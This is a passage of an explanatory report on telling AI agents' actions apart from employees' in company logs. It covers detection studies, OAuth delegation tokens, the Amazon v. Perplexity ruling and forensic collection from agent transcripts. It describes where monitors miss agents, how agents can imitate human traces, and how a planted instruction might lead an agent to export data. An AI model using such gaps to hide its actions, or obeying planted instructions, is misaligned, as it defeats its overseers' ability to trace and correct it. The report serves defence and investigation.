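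To test this, Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't agents, and nine harmless workloads on one Windows workstation, and repeated the set five times. The agents contacted real AI services with invalid keys, so no model made any decisions. The harmless workloads were three twins, five ordinary development tasks, and a program that had inherited an AI-related setting without using AI.

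The researchers compared their program, Agent Detector, with three simpler methods. The first looked only for the names of known AI programs. The second flagged any interpreter (a program, such as Python, that runs scripts) that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. The third applied the same test to every program. Agent Detector also looked for commands, but only after finding evidence that the program was communicating with a language model.

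| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

A program counts as detected if the method flagged it in most of the five repeats. Each behavioural rule flagged four harmless workloads: the three twins and a routine package installation. On the same workstation, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer. Agent Detector found all three AI components too.

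Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers corrected its rules after seeing earlier versions flag one of the harmless workloads and miss four agents. The tool detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five repeats. The scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, when its connection is easiest to identify.

That last advantage disappears quickly. Many AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the address alone doesn't show which service a program is using. Agent Detector therefore checks the DNS cache, a temporary list of the names the computer has recently looked up and their addresses. In the tests, the providers' entries in the cache expired after one to five minutes, while the agents' connections stayed open.

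In normal use, the program scans once an hour. If an agent opens one connection at a random moment and keeps it open, the chance of a scan within the next five minutes is about one in 12. Some providers, including Anthropic, have their own addresses, which avoids the problem.

An agent that connects intermittently is also easy to miss. Canale and Soulis ran one that contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and closed each connection after five. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. If the agent worked all day and each scan had the same independent chance of finding it, eight hourly scans would find it at least once about 98% of the time (1 − 0.625⁸). So the program could be good at detecting that an employee uses an agent but fail to show what the agent did at a particular moment.

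A scan at 02:00 might show that the manager's agent was running, but it wouldn't show which program contacted the customer database for the 02:14 export. Continuous monitoring could record that. Canale and Soulis mention Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that can record when programs start, which connections they open and which domain names they look up, but they didn't test it. If Sysmon recorded a program contacting an AI provider and then the database at 02:14, that would be strong evidence that an agent made the export. If the laptop was off at the time, the export must have come from somewhere else, such as an agent on a vendor's server or a thief with the key.

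Agent Detector ignores browsers' connections to AI services because it leaves web use to other controls. It may find an installed AI browser or extension, but it doesn't show whether the employee or the agent was operating it. For an agent in the manager's browser, the website's record of mouse and keyboard events would be more useful.

### Why behaviour works on the web but not against a twin

Behaviour distinguished agents from people almost perfectly on the test websites, but it could not distinguish agents from harmless programs on the Windows workstation. These findings are compatible because the web studies compared agents mainly with people using a mouse and keyboard, while Canale and Soulis compared agents with other software.

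Choudhary and colleagues traced the signal in their data to Playwright, the library through which Claude controlled the browser. Playwright sends clicks and scrolling commands without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces. The researchers had designed other features to capture an agent's cycle of pausing, thinking and acting, but their classifier still detected every agent when they removed all of those features. It had learned to recognise browser automation, which an ordinary script can also use.

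None of these studies tested a fixed script that operated the same pages through Playwright, which would be the web equivalent of a behavioural twin. The crawlers on Kang's site didn't click or type. Choudhary and colleagues generated their bot sessions from assumed statistical distributions, so their results can't show how well the method separates agents from real scripts. Wang and colleagues included no conventional bots.

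An agent and a script may still differ in ways that the rules on the Windows workstation didn't cover. Lugoloobi and colleagues could often tell models apart even when all of them used the same harness, so the model itself affects the timing and choice of actions. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that the size and timing of encrypted messages between a user and an agent also vary with what the agent is doing. Canale and Soulis accept that a detector using such details might separate many real agents from real scripts. It could never separate an agent from a script that leaves identical traces, but most scripts don't. Canale and Soulis leave testing such a detector to future work, so how well it would work is an open question.

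This limits what the web evidence could establish about the 02:14 export. If the site recorded a click with no mouse movement before it, the manager probably didn't make the export by hand. She could still have written a script to make it, and that matters for responsibility because she would have chosen the script's steps herself.

### Imitation and updates

Software can be made to imitate a person's traces, so a session that looks human doesn't prove that a person was there. Kang and colleagues say their system could not identify an agent that imitated human browsing perfectly. This limitation matters most in insider cases, where someone may have a reason to disguise what happened.

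Fingerprints also change without any attempt at disguise. The browser fingerprint of ChatGPT's agent changed while Wang and colleagues were collecting data. Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect it to need regular updates. Canale and Soulis had a similar problem with their list of known tools. They had treated a folder as evidence of GitHub's command-line agent, but another Copilot product turned out to use it too, so their program reported traces of a tool that wasn't installed.

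An investigator who examines the export six months later would therefore need sample sessions from the version of the agent that was running that night. If the vendor has since replaced that version, the investigator may be unable to make new samples.

### What survives in application and cloud logs

Most insider threat analytics use application and cloud logs, which omit much of this evidence. What the logs keep varies by product, but an entry with only the items on NIST's list would include roughly the following.

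| Evidence | Does it survive in an ordinary application log? |
|---|---|
| Mouse movements, key presses and scrolling | No |
| The browser's TLS message | Rarely |
| HTTP headers | Sometimes the browser's stated name, seldom the rest |
| Time between actions | Yes, but only for actions the application logs |
| Network address | Usually |
| The program on the laptop and the other services it contacted | No |

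The evidence that worked best on the test websites is the least likely to reach the log. An application can record that the account exported 6,000 customer records without recording whether anyone moved a mouse. The TLS message often never reaches the application, because a separate server handles the encryption and passes on only the decrypted request. An agent that uses the database's API leaves no mouse or keyboard evidence.

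The name a browser reports, called its user-agent string, can expose some agents. In Kang's tests, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT consistently reported headless Chrome, a version that runs without a visible window. But a program can report any name, and an employee's own browser often reports the same name when an agent uses it as when she does. Wang and colleagues note that the user-agent string and network address don't distinguish such agents from people.

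Timing is the behavioural evidence most likely to survive, but it was the worst at recognising people on Kang's site, with an F1 of 0.54. Those measurements included every request the browser made, even for images and other parts of a page. An audit log usually has far fewer entries, so its timing would probably be less informative. The 02:14 export has only one entry, which gives the hour but no rhythm.

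A longer series of actions gives an investigator more evidence. If the lawyer's account opens 300 files at intervals of exactly two seconds, she almost certainly didn't open them by hand. But her agent, a backup program and a "download folder" button could all produce the same pattern. Without the name of the program or the service it contacted, the investigator again can't tell which of them was responsible.

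A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says that looking for technical differences between agents and people is futile because agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as people. The engineer recommends monitoring agents as if they were human. This is reasonable advice for finding harmful activity, because a stolen customer file needs attention whoever took it. It is less useful when an investigator must decide whether the manager took the file. The web studies also show that looking for technical differences can be worthwhile when the site records mouse and keyboard events.

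A company that runs its own web application could preserve some of this evidence by having the site classify each session and write the result into the audit log. Suppose the classifier labels 99% of agent sessions and 5% of human sessions as "agent". If the manager and her agent each account for half of the sessions, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(agent | label "agent") = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

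If an employee's agent accounts for only one session in 100, the same label would be right about 17% of the time. The classifier is therefore much more useful on an account the company already knows is shared than for searching the whole workforce for agents. Most companies couldn't add it to software they rent from a vendor, because the vendor controls the page and the log.

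## Giving agents identities of their own

Behavioural traces can suggest that an agent made the 02:14 export. If the sales manager's reporting agent has its own identity and presents its own credential to the customer database, the log can give more direct evidence by listing the agent by name. For this to work, someone has to manage the agent's account, and the credential has to show whom the agent is working for.

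### Looking after accounts that belong to software

Companies had accounts for software long before they had agents, and often managed those accounts badly. When an employee resigns, HR tells IT, which closes her account. Nobody tells IT when a script or an agent finishes its work, so its account stays open until someone remembers it.

Good management of non-human identities starts with an inventory that lists each account, what it can reach and which program uses it. Each account has a named owner who can explain its purpose, and it gets only the permissions its job requires. Its credentials expire quickly, and software automatically replaces, or rotates, them. When the job ends, the owner removes the account.

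The manager's agent, for example, might have permission to read sales totals but not to export the customer file. Its credential might last an hour. A credential stolen at a random moment stays valid for, on average, another half of its lifetime, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a key that the company changes once a year.

An agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services after the company revokes its access, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. The paper recommends deleting the agent's identity centrally and signaling every connected service to do the same.

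The Non-Human Identities Top 10 (2025) ranks the faults OWASP considers most serious in accounts of this kind. Seven of them are directly relevant to the manager's agent.

| OWASP's entry | How it could arise with the reporting agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Improper offboarding | The manager changes jobs, and the agent keeps its access |
| 2. Secret leakage | Someone pastes the agent's key into a shared script or a chat message |
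| 3. Vulnerable third-party identity | Attackers break into the outside platform that runs the agent |
| 5. Excessive privileges | The agent can export every customer record but needs only sales totals |
| 7. Long-lived secrets | The same key works for years |
| 9. Reuse of an identity | Other programs share the agent's account, so the log can't tell them apart |
| 10. Human use of a non-human identity | A person signs in as the agent |

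The other three concern weak login methods, badly configured cloud systems, and poor separation between test systems and live ones.

In the tenth entry, a person uses a machine's account, the reverse of an agent using a person's login. Developers sometimes do this for innocent reasons, such as repairing a failed job by hand or getting a permission their own account lacks, and the log then lists the machine. If the manager copied her agent's key and made the 02:14 export herself, the log would name the agent. Giving the agent its own identity therefore removes one source of false log entries but creates another, which a dishonest employee could use to blame the agent.

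The best protection is a credential that people never handle. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a system built on SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software. The system checks properties that the agent can't choose for itself, such as where it runs and which service account it runs under, then issues a credential that expires within minutes. The manager would have no permanent key to copy, though she could still change the agent's instructions.

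### Exchanging one token for another

An account in the agent's name doesn't show that the agent was working for the manager. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) is the main standard for recording both the agent and the person it acts for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693. It predates today's agents and applies to any program that acts for someone else.

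The tokens in question are usually JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short signed files made up of labelled statements called claims. For the reporting agent, an exchange would go as follows:

1. The manager signs in and gets a token that identifies her, the subject token.
2. The agent gets a token that identifies it, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both to the company's authorisation server, along with the name of the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants there.
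4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager. Her token can include a "may_act" claim that names the agent as eligible.
5. The server issues a new token for the customer database, with an expiry time and a list of permissions.
6. The agent presents the new token to the database, which checks it and carries out the request.

The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the manager's token, it can use the new token only to impersonate her. Even if it sends both, whether the new token identifies the agent depends on the server's policy.

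| | Impersonation token | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Service it is for ("aud") | `customer-db` | `customer-db` |
| Expiry ("exp") | 03:00 | 03:00 |
| Permission ("scope") | `export` | `export` |
| Subject ("sub") | `sales.manager` | `sales.manager` |
| Actor ("act") | Absent | `{"sub": "report-agent"}` |
| Resulting log line | `02:14 export customers user=sales.manager` | `02:14 export customers user=sales.manager actor=report-agent` |

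In a real token, the expiry time is a number of seconds. The log lines are illustrative, because the standard covers tokens, not logs. The second line would appear only if the database's developers had programmed it to read the actor claim and log it. The monitoring software would also have to read the new field. Both tokens have the manager as their subject, so UEBA software that looks only at the user field would add either export to her baseline.

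An actor claim doesn't by itself mean that an AI agent was involved. In Jones and colleagues' example, the actor is an administrator's account, `admin@example.net`, working on behalf of a user. An analyst would have to look the name up in the inventory to learn whether it belongs to a person, a script or an agent.

Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief who copied the delegation token could export the file, and the log would show the agent acting for the manager. Companies can prevent this by tying the token to a secret key that stays with the agent. The database then rejects the token unless the sender proves that it holds the key.

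The manager's own token would also probably have expired by 02:14, when the export ran. The standard allows the server to issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access while the user is absent, but describes this as unusual. Alternatively, the agent could work under its own authority at night. The token's subject would then be `report-agent`, and the token would not need an actor claim or identify the manager. Only the inventory, which lists her as the agent's owner, would connect her to the export.

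### When the agent passes work to another agent

Suppose the reporting agent asks a second agent, `export-agent`, to fetch the customer data. The second agent can exchange the token it receives for a new one, using its own token to show who it is. The relevant claims in the result are:

```json
{
  "aud": "customer-db",
  "sub": "sales.manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "export-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "report-agent"
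    }
  }
}
```

A database that recorded all of this would write a line such as:

```text
02:14 export customers user=sales.manager actor=export-agent via=report-agent
```

The outer actor is the one making the request, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Jones and colleagues require the database to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. If the company has banned `report-agent` from exporting customer data, the database can't use the inner claim to enforce the ban. The authorisation server would have to enforce it by refusing `export-agent` the token.

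The chain also depends on each agent making the exchange. If the reporting agent instead gives its own bearer token to the second agent, the log will list the reporting agent as the actor. The claims identify agents rather than tasks, so two tasks that the same agent does for the manager can produce identical subject and actor claims. The delegation identifiers that Mishra and Sharad propose would therefore still be useful.

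Each exchange can narrow the permissions, so that the second agent can read one table instead of ten. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that contacting a central server for each exchange adds delay. It discusses two alternative token formats, Biscuits and Macaroons, which let an agent restrict a token itself before passing it on. However, there is no simple way to cancel every copy of these tokens further down the chain.

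Revocation can also be a problem with exchanged tokens, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the manager's token may leave the second agent's token working until it expires. In an hour, an agent that makes ten requests a second can make 36,000. The OpenID paper suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the token's lifetime. A limit of 20 operations would stop this agent after two seconds.

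### Two arguments for separation

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues that agents should use delegation instead of impersonating users, because nobody is clearly accountable when a log omits the agent. WorkOS, which sells login software, supported the lead editor's time on the paper, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's products, and the paper openly discusses the limits of existing standards.

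According to the paper, OAuth works well when one company controls the agent and its tools and the user is present, but less well when tasks run for hours or cross into another company's systems. SPIFFE has a similar limit, because an outside service can't inspect the infrastructure the agent runs on.

For work that continues after the user leaves, the paper recommends sending approval requests to the user's phone. A standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication does this without requiring the user to be in the session. If the company had used it for large exports, the manager would have received a request at 02:14, and the record would show whether she approved it. An approval would be much better evidence of her authority than a permission she granted a month earlier. But too many requests may train her to approve everything.

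Agents that serve a group are harder to handle. Five salespeople who give instructions to one agent in a chat channel may have different permissions, but a token with a single subject can identify only one of them. The OpenID paper found no widely used protocol for this case.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, by two employees of the vendor Aurite AI, starts from how agents differ from older software. Agents may exist for only one task, they choose their own actions, and anyone who can call an API can create one. Requiring a person to register each agent beforehand will therefore cause delays, or people will skip the registration.

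The paper treats identity as one of five necessary functions, along with discovering agents, deciding whether to permit each action, keeping a record that outsiders can verify, and tracking what each agent consists of. It calls an identity with no policy attached "a label", since knowing an agent's name doesn't stop it from exporting a file. But a label alone is useful for UEBA, because separate baselines depend on it.

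The label, like a gateway's delegation identifier, has to come from a source the agent can't control. *Five Primitives* takes it from the credential that secures the network connection.

The system requires a helper program beside each agent to fetch and renew credentials. The vendor calls this requirement the largest obstacle to adoption it has met. The first agent a company connects needs several times as much code as an uncontrolled one, although later agents can reuse most of it. If the service that approves actions fails, every agent under its control stops.

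Aurite AI has built the identity function and runs it in a few private pilots, but reports no measured outcomes. The OpenID paper reports none either. Both make a good logical case that separate identities would improve logs, but neither shows how much this would help detect insider misconduct.

### Standards and products so far

In a draft concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents, and they ask for comments. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, which is used to create and remove accounts across many services. NIST also began a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The concept paper shows the direction of NIST's work, but companies can't certify their agents against it.

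The IETF has several relevant proposals. The following were drafts in October 2025, when the OpenID paper described them:

- *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users* sets out how a user authorises an agent and how the resulting token identifies both.
- An extension to SCIM would add an "AgenticIdentity" record, so that a company could create and delete agents in its applications much as it does staff accounts.
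- Web Bot Auth would let an agent sign its web requests, which a site could verify whatever network address they came from.

In a newer proposal on the actor claim, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards provide no consistent way to represent the actor across token types or to classify what kind of entity it is. With a common classification, analysts would not have to look up each name to find out whether it belongs to an AI agent. The proposal was an individual's first draft, published in April and due to expire on 1 November 2026, and its publication doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it.

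Large vendors have released products without waiting for the standards. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID puts agents in the same directory as staff and lets a company name a human sponsor for each. AWS offers AgentCore Identity, which gives an agent its own workload identity and stores the tokens it needs for other services. Google Cloud can issue SPIFFE identities to agents that run on its platform. Okta's Cross App Access lets a company's login service approve connections between an agent and other applications, so individual employees no longer make those decisions without IT's knowledge.

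These products should make separate identities much easier to adopt, especially where one vendor runs both the agent and the login service. An agent that works across several vendors' systems may still have a different identity in each. The OpenID paper found little interoperability between such products in 2025 and warned that proprietary systems would multiply the work and the security risks.

### Where the agent's name still goes missing

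A browser agent can have its own identity in the company's directory and never present it. If the manager's agent clicks "export" in her logged-in browser, the database receives her session cookie, the small file that proves she has signed in, and no token exchange takes place. The OpenID paper describes these actions as nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's. That is too pessimistic for sites that record mouse and keyboard events, but fair for those that keep only ordinary logs.

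Web Bot Auth could fill part of this gap. The cookie would identify the manager, and the signature would identify the agent's platform. The log would be accurate only if the browser signed the agent's requests but not the manager's own clicks, and the site recorded the difference. The signature also wouldn't prove that the manager had authorised the export. Web Bot Auth is mainly for well-behaved agents to identify themselves, and a dishonest employee could choose an agent that doesn't use it.

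Under the JWT standard, programs must ignore claims they don't understand unless a particular use requires otherwise. An older database that receives a delegation token may therefore read the subject, skip the actor and log the export under the manager's name. The log entry is then the same as for impersonation, even though the company set up delegation correctly.

Many older applications can't accept such tokens. The OpenID paper suggests putting a gateway in front of them to check the agent's token and exchange it for the simple API key the application expects. The gateway's log identifies both the manager and the agent, but the application's log shows only the account that owns the key, so an investigator would have to match the two logs.

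The same loss can happen in newer systems. When an agent connects to a tool through an MCP server, that server often has to sign in to another service. The OpenID paper found that MCP didn't yet fully standardise this second sign-in, so developers built their own versions. If one of those versions used the server's general account, the final service's log would contain neither the manager nor her agent.

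Separate identities also mean more permissions to manage. A careful system allows an action only if the person, the agent and the token all have permission for it:

allowed = P(person) ∩ P(agent) ∩ scope

Here P is the set of actions each may take, and ∩ means that only actions in every set remain. If the manager may export the customer file but her agent may only read sales totals, the database will block the agent's export, which it would allow under a shared login. If the database instead allows anything that either of them may do, the agent could give the manager data she has no right to see.

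Administrators have to keep all these permissions up to date. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each use four services, which makes 20,000 sets of permissions to review. If every employee adopts three agents that use the same four services, the company has another 60,000 to review. Administrators may respond by giving every agent the same broad role, which brings back the excessive privileges on OWASP's list.

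Unsanctioned agents are the most serious gap because they never request an identity. *Five Primitives* argues that this is why giving agents identities can't replace discovering them.

The paper proposes comparing several sources, such as program code, running software and issued credentials. A credential in use that matches no known program deserves attention, while an agent that exists only in unused code probably doesn't. Aurite AI has written a tool to scan for agents, but its product doesn't use it yet.

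Registration doesn't always identify anyone, either. MCP used dynamic client registration, which let any program register itself and obtain credentials. The OpenID paper criticises this for creating large numbers of clients with no connection to a real developer or organisation. An agent registered this way may have a unique identifier that an investigator can't trace to anyone.

A blank actor field, like a missing gateway record, doesn't show that a person acted. *Five Primitives* describes a similar mistake in Aurite AI's own software. A program for checking records verified nothing for 50 days, but its status showed that it was ready because the status depended on the absence of an error. A log that treats every entry without an agent's name as human has the same flaw. It would be safer to record "person" only when there is positive evidence, such as a fresh approval on the employee's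 phone, and "unknown" otherwise.

### Must an agent identify itself? Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on agents in other people's accounts concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can shop from a customer's Amazon account once she signs in. In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) said it had repeatedly asked the company to make Comet identify itself, and that Perplexity had refused.

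Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to use a distinctive user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Employees may face a similar choice. If the security team blocks every agent that identifies itself, employees have a reason to use agents that don't.

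Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the rest of the case. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

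On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under either law. The CFAA applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without permission, so the judges had to decide who had accessed Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes their conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's, since Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the store, but the court disagreed. The court also held that an AI agent is not a person, so the assistant couldn't be responsible under the law.

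The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for agents. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general rule for agents, according to Retail Insight Network.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused to reinstate the ban on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This ruling concerned only the temporary injunction, so the lawsuit continues.

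Amazon has since changed its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. A day earlier, Amazon had started blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, partly because it doesn't identify itself while browsing. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon also says Muse appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta says it keeps the credentials in secure storage and that the agent can use them without seeing them.

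So far, no court has decided that an agent using a customer's account must identify itself. The August decision makes the CFAA a weak basis for such a duty, at least on similar facts, but leaves open whether a website can impose one through its terms. An employer is in a stronger position with its own systems because it can make identification a condition of using an agent at work, although it may need technical controls to enforce the rule.

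The court treated the customer as the one who accessed Amazon, even when software chose where to click. That ruling can't replace an accurate log, because someone investigating a suspicious order would still want to know whether the customer or the assistant selected the product.

### What the label tells an analyst

When separate identities work, the analyst gets a reliable actor label on each event, and UEBA software can keep a baseline for each actor. The analyst can also stop the agent without locking the manager out of her account. In the system that *Five Primitives* describes, a stop order takes effect at the agent's next request, even if its credential has not expired.

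Logging an agent under its own identity doesn't explain why it acted. Suppose the log entry for a 02:14 export lists `sales.manager` as the user and `report-agent` as the actor, and the company has tied the agent's credentials to a key that neither the manager nor a thief could copy. The analyst can then rule out that the manager ran the export by hand or that a thief ran it with a copied token. But the entry would be the same whether the manager ordered the export, the agent made a mistake or the agent followed a planted instruction.

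An agent can also change while its identity stays the same. If an attacker tampers with a software component or a tool description that the model reads, the agent will still present a valid credential and might request only permitted actions. *Five Primitives* notes that distinguishing such tampering from a bad choice by the model requires a record of the agent's components, which an identity system doesn't collect.

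## Reconstructing an incident afterwards

Even if the log of the 02:14 export records both the sales manager and her reporting agent, an investigator still has to find out what the manager asked for, what the agent read and which steps it took. The evidence is spread across the company's systems, the manager's laptop and the AI provider's servers, and some of it disappears within an hour.

### What to collect, and how long it lasts

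In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) report what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram. They read its source code, installed it on a virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

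The table assumes that the manager's agent is OpenClaw, and the details of its files come from their study. The figures for the model provider come from a company blog post, Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026).

| Evidence | What it could show about the export | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs and open connections | Which program started which, and which one contacted the database | Until the program stops, unless monitoring software recorded it |
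| OpenClaw's register of sub-agents | Whether the agent handed the job to another agent | 60 minutes by default |
| OpenClaw's runtime log | When each tool call started and ended | 24 hours |
| Identity-provider and application logs | Which account and credential reached the database, and from where | Depends on the product and the company's settings |
| Model provider's records | What the model received and returned | 30 days by default for OpenAI's API, and no time at all under zero-retention terms |
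| Configuration and memory files | What the agent could do, and which facts it had saved | Until the next edit, though OpenClaw keeps some old configurations |
| Emails, web pages and documents the agent read | Whether one of them contained a planted instruction | Until the owner changes or deletes them |
| Session transcript | The request, the tool calls and their results | Until someone removes it |

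Investigators generally collect the shortest-lived evidence first. If an analyst opens the case at 09:00, the register of sub-agents has probably dropped its entry for the export. The analyst would then copy the laptop's memory and runtime log, and ask the IT department and the model provider to suspend automatic deletion. The analyst can usually leave the database's log for a few hours.

Restarting the agent to see what it does would be a mistake, because OpenClaw deletes old runtime logs when it starts. It also keeps those logs in a temporary folder that many Linux systems empty when they reboot, and switching the laptop off loses everything in memory. But an agent that keeps running may go on changing or exporting files. A sensible compromise is to revoke the agent's credentials and disconnect the laptop from the network, then copy its memory and disk before anyone shuts it down.

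The provider's copy is valuable because the employee can't edit it, but a company that discovers the export five weeks later will have missed the 30-day limit. Companies that negotiate zero retention to protect their data also give up this evidence. If an agent runs its model locally, there is no provider, and the only record of what the model received may be on the computer of the person under investigation. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) studies the traces left by Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, which are programs for running models locally.

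### What an agent's own files can show

OpenClaw's transcript is the richest single source that Gruber and Hilgert found. Each tool call has an identifier, and the entry for its result has the same identifier, a timestamp and an error flag. An investigator could find the call that exported the customer file, read what it returned, and work backwards through the session to the message that led to the export. If the agent had read a customer's email shortly before, the transcript might hold a copy even if the sender had since deleted the original.

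When an instruction arrives through Telegram, the transcript also includes the sender's name, account number and the time. Those details would show whether the request for the export came from the manager's Telegram account, but not who was using her phone.

When the agent gives a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user", so an investigator could easily think a person wrote it. To see where the instruction came from, the investigator has to find the matching call in the main agent's transcript. Scheduled jobs have their own run history, which could show that the 02:14 export began without any message from the manager that night. However, either the manager or the agent could have created the schedule.

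OpenClaw doesn't save the full text it sends to the model, so the investigator has to reconstruct it. The most recent configuration backup from before the export is the best guide to the agent's settings at the time. The investigator can sometimes piece together earlier versions of the agent's memory files from the transcript, which records what the agent wrote to them but not changes that the manager made in a text editor. She could have added an instruction to a memory file on Monday and removed it on Wednesday without leaving a trace in the transcript.

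The transcript may also include the model's reasoning. Some models return their full reasoning to OpenClaw, while Claude and Gemini return summaries. Gruber and Hilgert found Gemini's summaries informative, but warn that a summary may omit what influenced the model.

Running the agent again won't establish what it did during the incident. In tests, the same request for a reminder could lead OpenClaw either to create a scheduled job or to edit a list of standing tasks, even though the testers had fixed every condition they could control. If the agent doesn't export the customer file in a re-run, it may still have done so during the incident.

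Other products leave much less evidence than OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with earlier studies of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, and of ChatGPT's mobile app. The AutoGen study recovered no structured record of tool calls, partly because newer versions had dropped the relevant logging. The ChatGPT app kept conversations but had no agent functions that could leave such a record. Gruber and Hilgert tested only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the software is changing quickly. Investigators should therefore check the file locations and time limits against the version they are examining.

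### Clocks, hashes and custody

To put events from different records in order, the investigator first has to align their clocks. Suppose the database logs the export at 02:14:05 and the transcript on the laptop logs the same call at 02:15:35. The laptop's clock is then about 90 seconds ahead of the database's, and the investigator can correct its other entries:

database time = laptop time − 90 seconds

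The correction should come from an event close to the time of the incident, because clocks drift, and one that both systems certainly recorded, such as a request with a unique identifier. Time zones also need checking, because one log may use local time and another UTC, so their timestamps for the same event would differ by hours.

Small clock errors can matter. Suppose that, by the recorded times, the agent read a customer's message 20 seconds before the export, but the two clocks could still disagree by 30 seconds after correction. The investigator can't tell from the times alone whether the agent read the message first, and therefore whether the message could have caused the export. The order of entries in the transcript would be better evidence.

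When copying the transcript, the investigator calculates its cryptographic hash, a short value that software derives from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different value, so an expert who gets the same hash from the copy a year later knows the copy hasn't changed. The hash can't show whether the transcript was accurate when the investigator copied it.

The investigator also keeps a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. For example, the record might show that an analyst copied the laptop's disk at 09:40, locked the original away and gave the copy to an outside examiner at 14:00. If the manager later claims that the company planted the evidence, the company would rely mainly on this record and the hashes to rebut the claim.

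Hashes can also protect a log while a system is still writing to it. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ∥ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone changes entry 50 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate the last 951 hashes. They can also cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To detect either, the company has to keep sending the latest hash to a place that person can't reach.

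*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool that applies this method to agents. The agent's vendor runs the log but can't edit it, and the customer can verify it. Such a tool makes later changes visible, but it can't prevent an agent or its user from submitting a false entry.

### A transcript the user can edit

OpenClaw's transcript is an ordinary text file in the user's home directory. The manager could open it the next morning and delete her request for the export. She could also insert a customer message containing a planted instruction, so that the agent appears to have obeyed an attacker. A hash taken at noon would not reveal either edit, because it can only show whether the file changed after noon.

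The investigator therefore needs to compare the transcript with other records. According to Gruber and Hilgert, a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in the transcript may indicate tampering. However, that log lasts only a day, and someone able to edit one file on the laptop can probably edit the other. The database's log and the model provider's records are better checks because the manager has no control over them. If the provider's copy shows her request and the transcript doesn't, the transcript has very likely been altered.

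Clumsy deletion is easier to deal with. When a user deletes a session through OpenClaw, the program removes the session from its index and renames the transcript, but leaves the file on the disk. To destroy the transcript, the manager would have to know this and erase the renamed file as well.

### When no record was written: Microsoft Copilot

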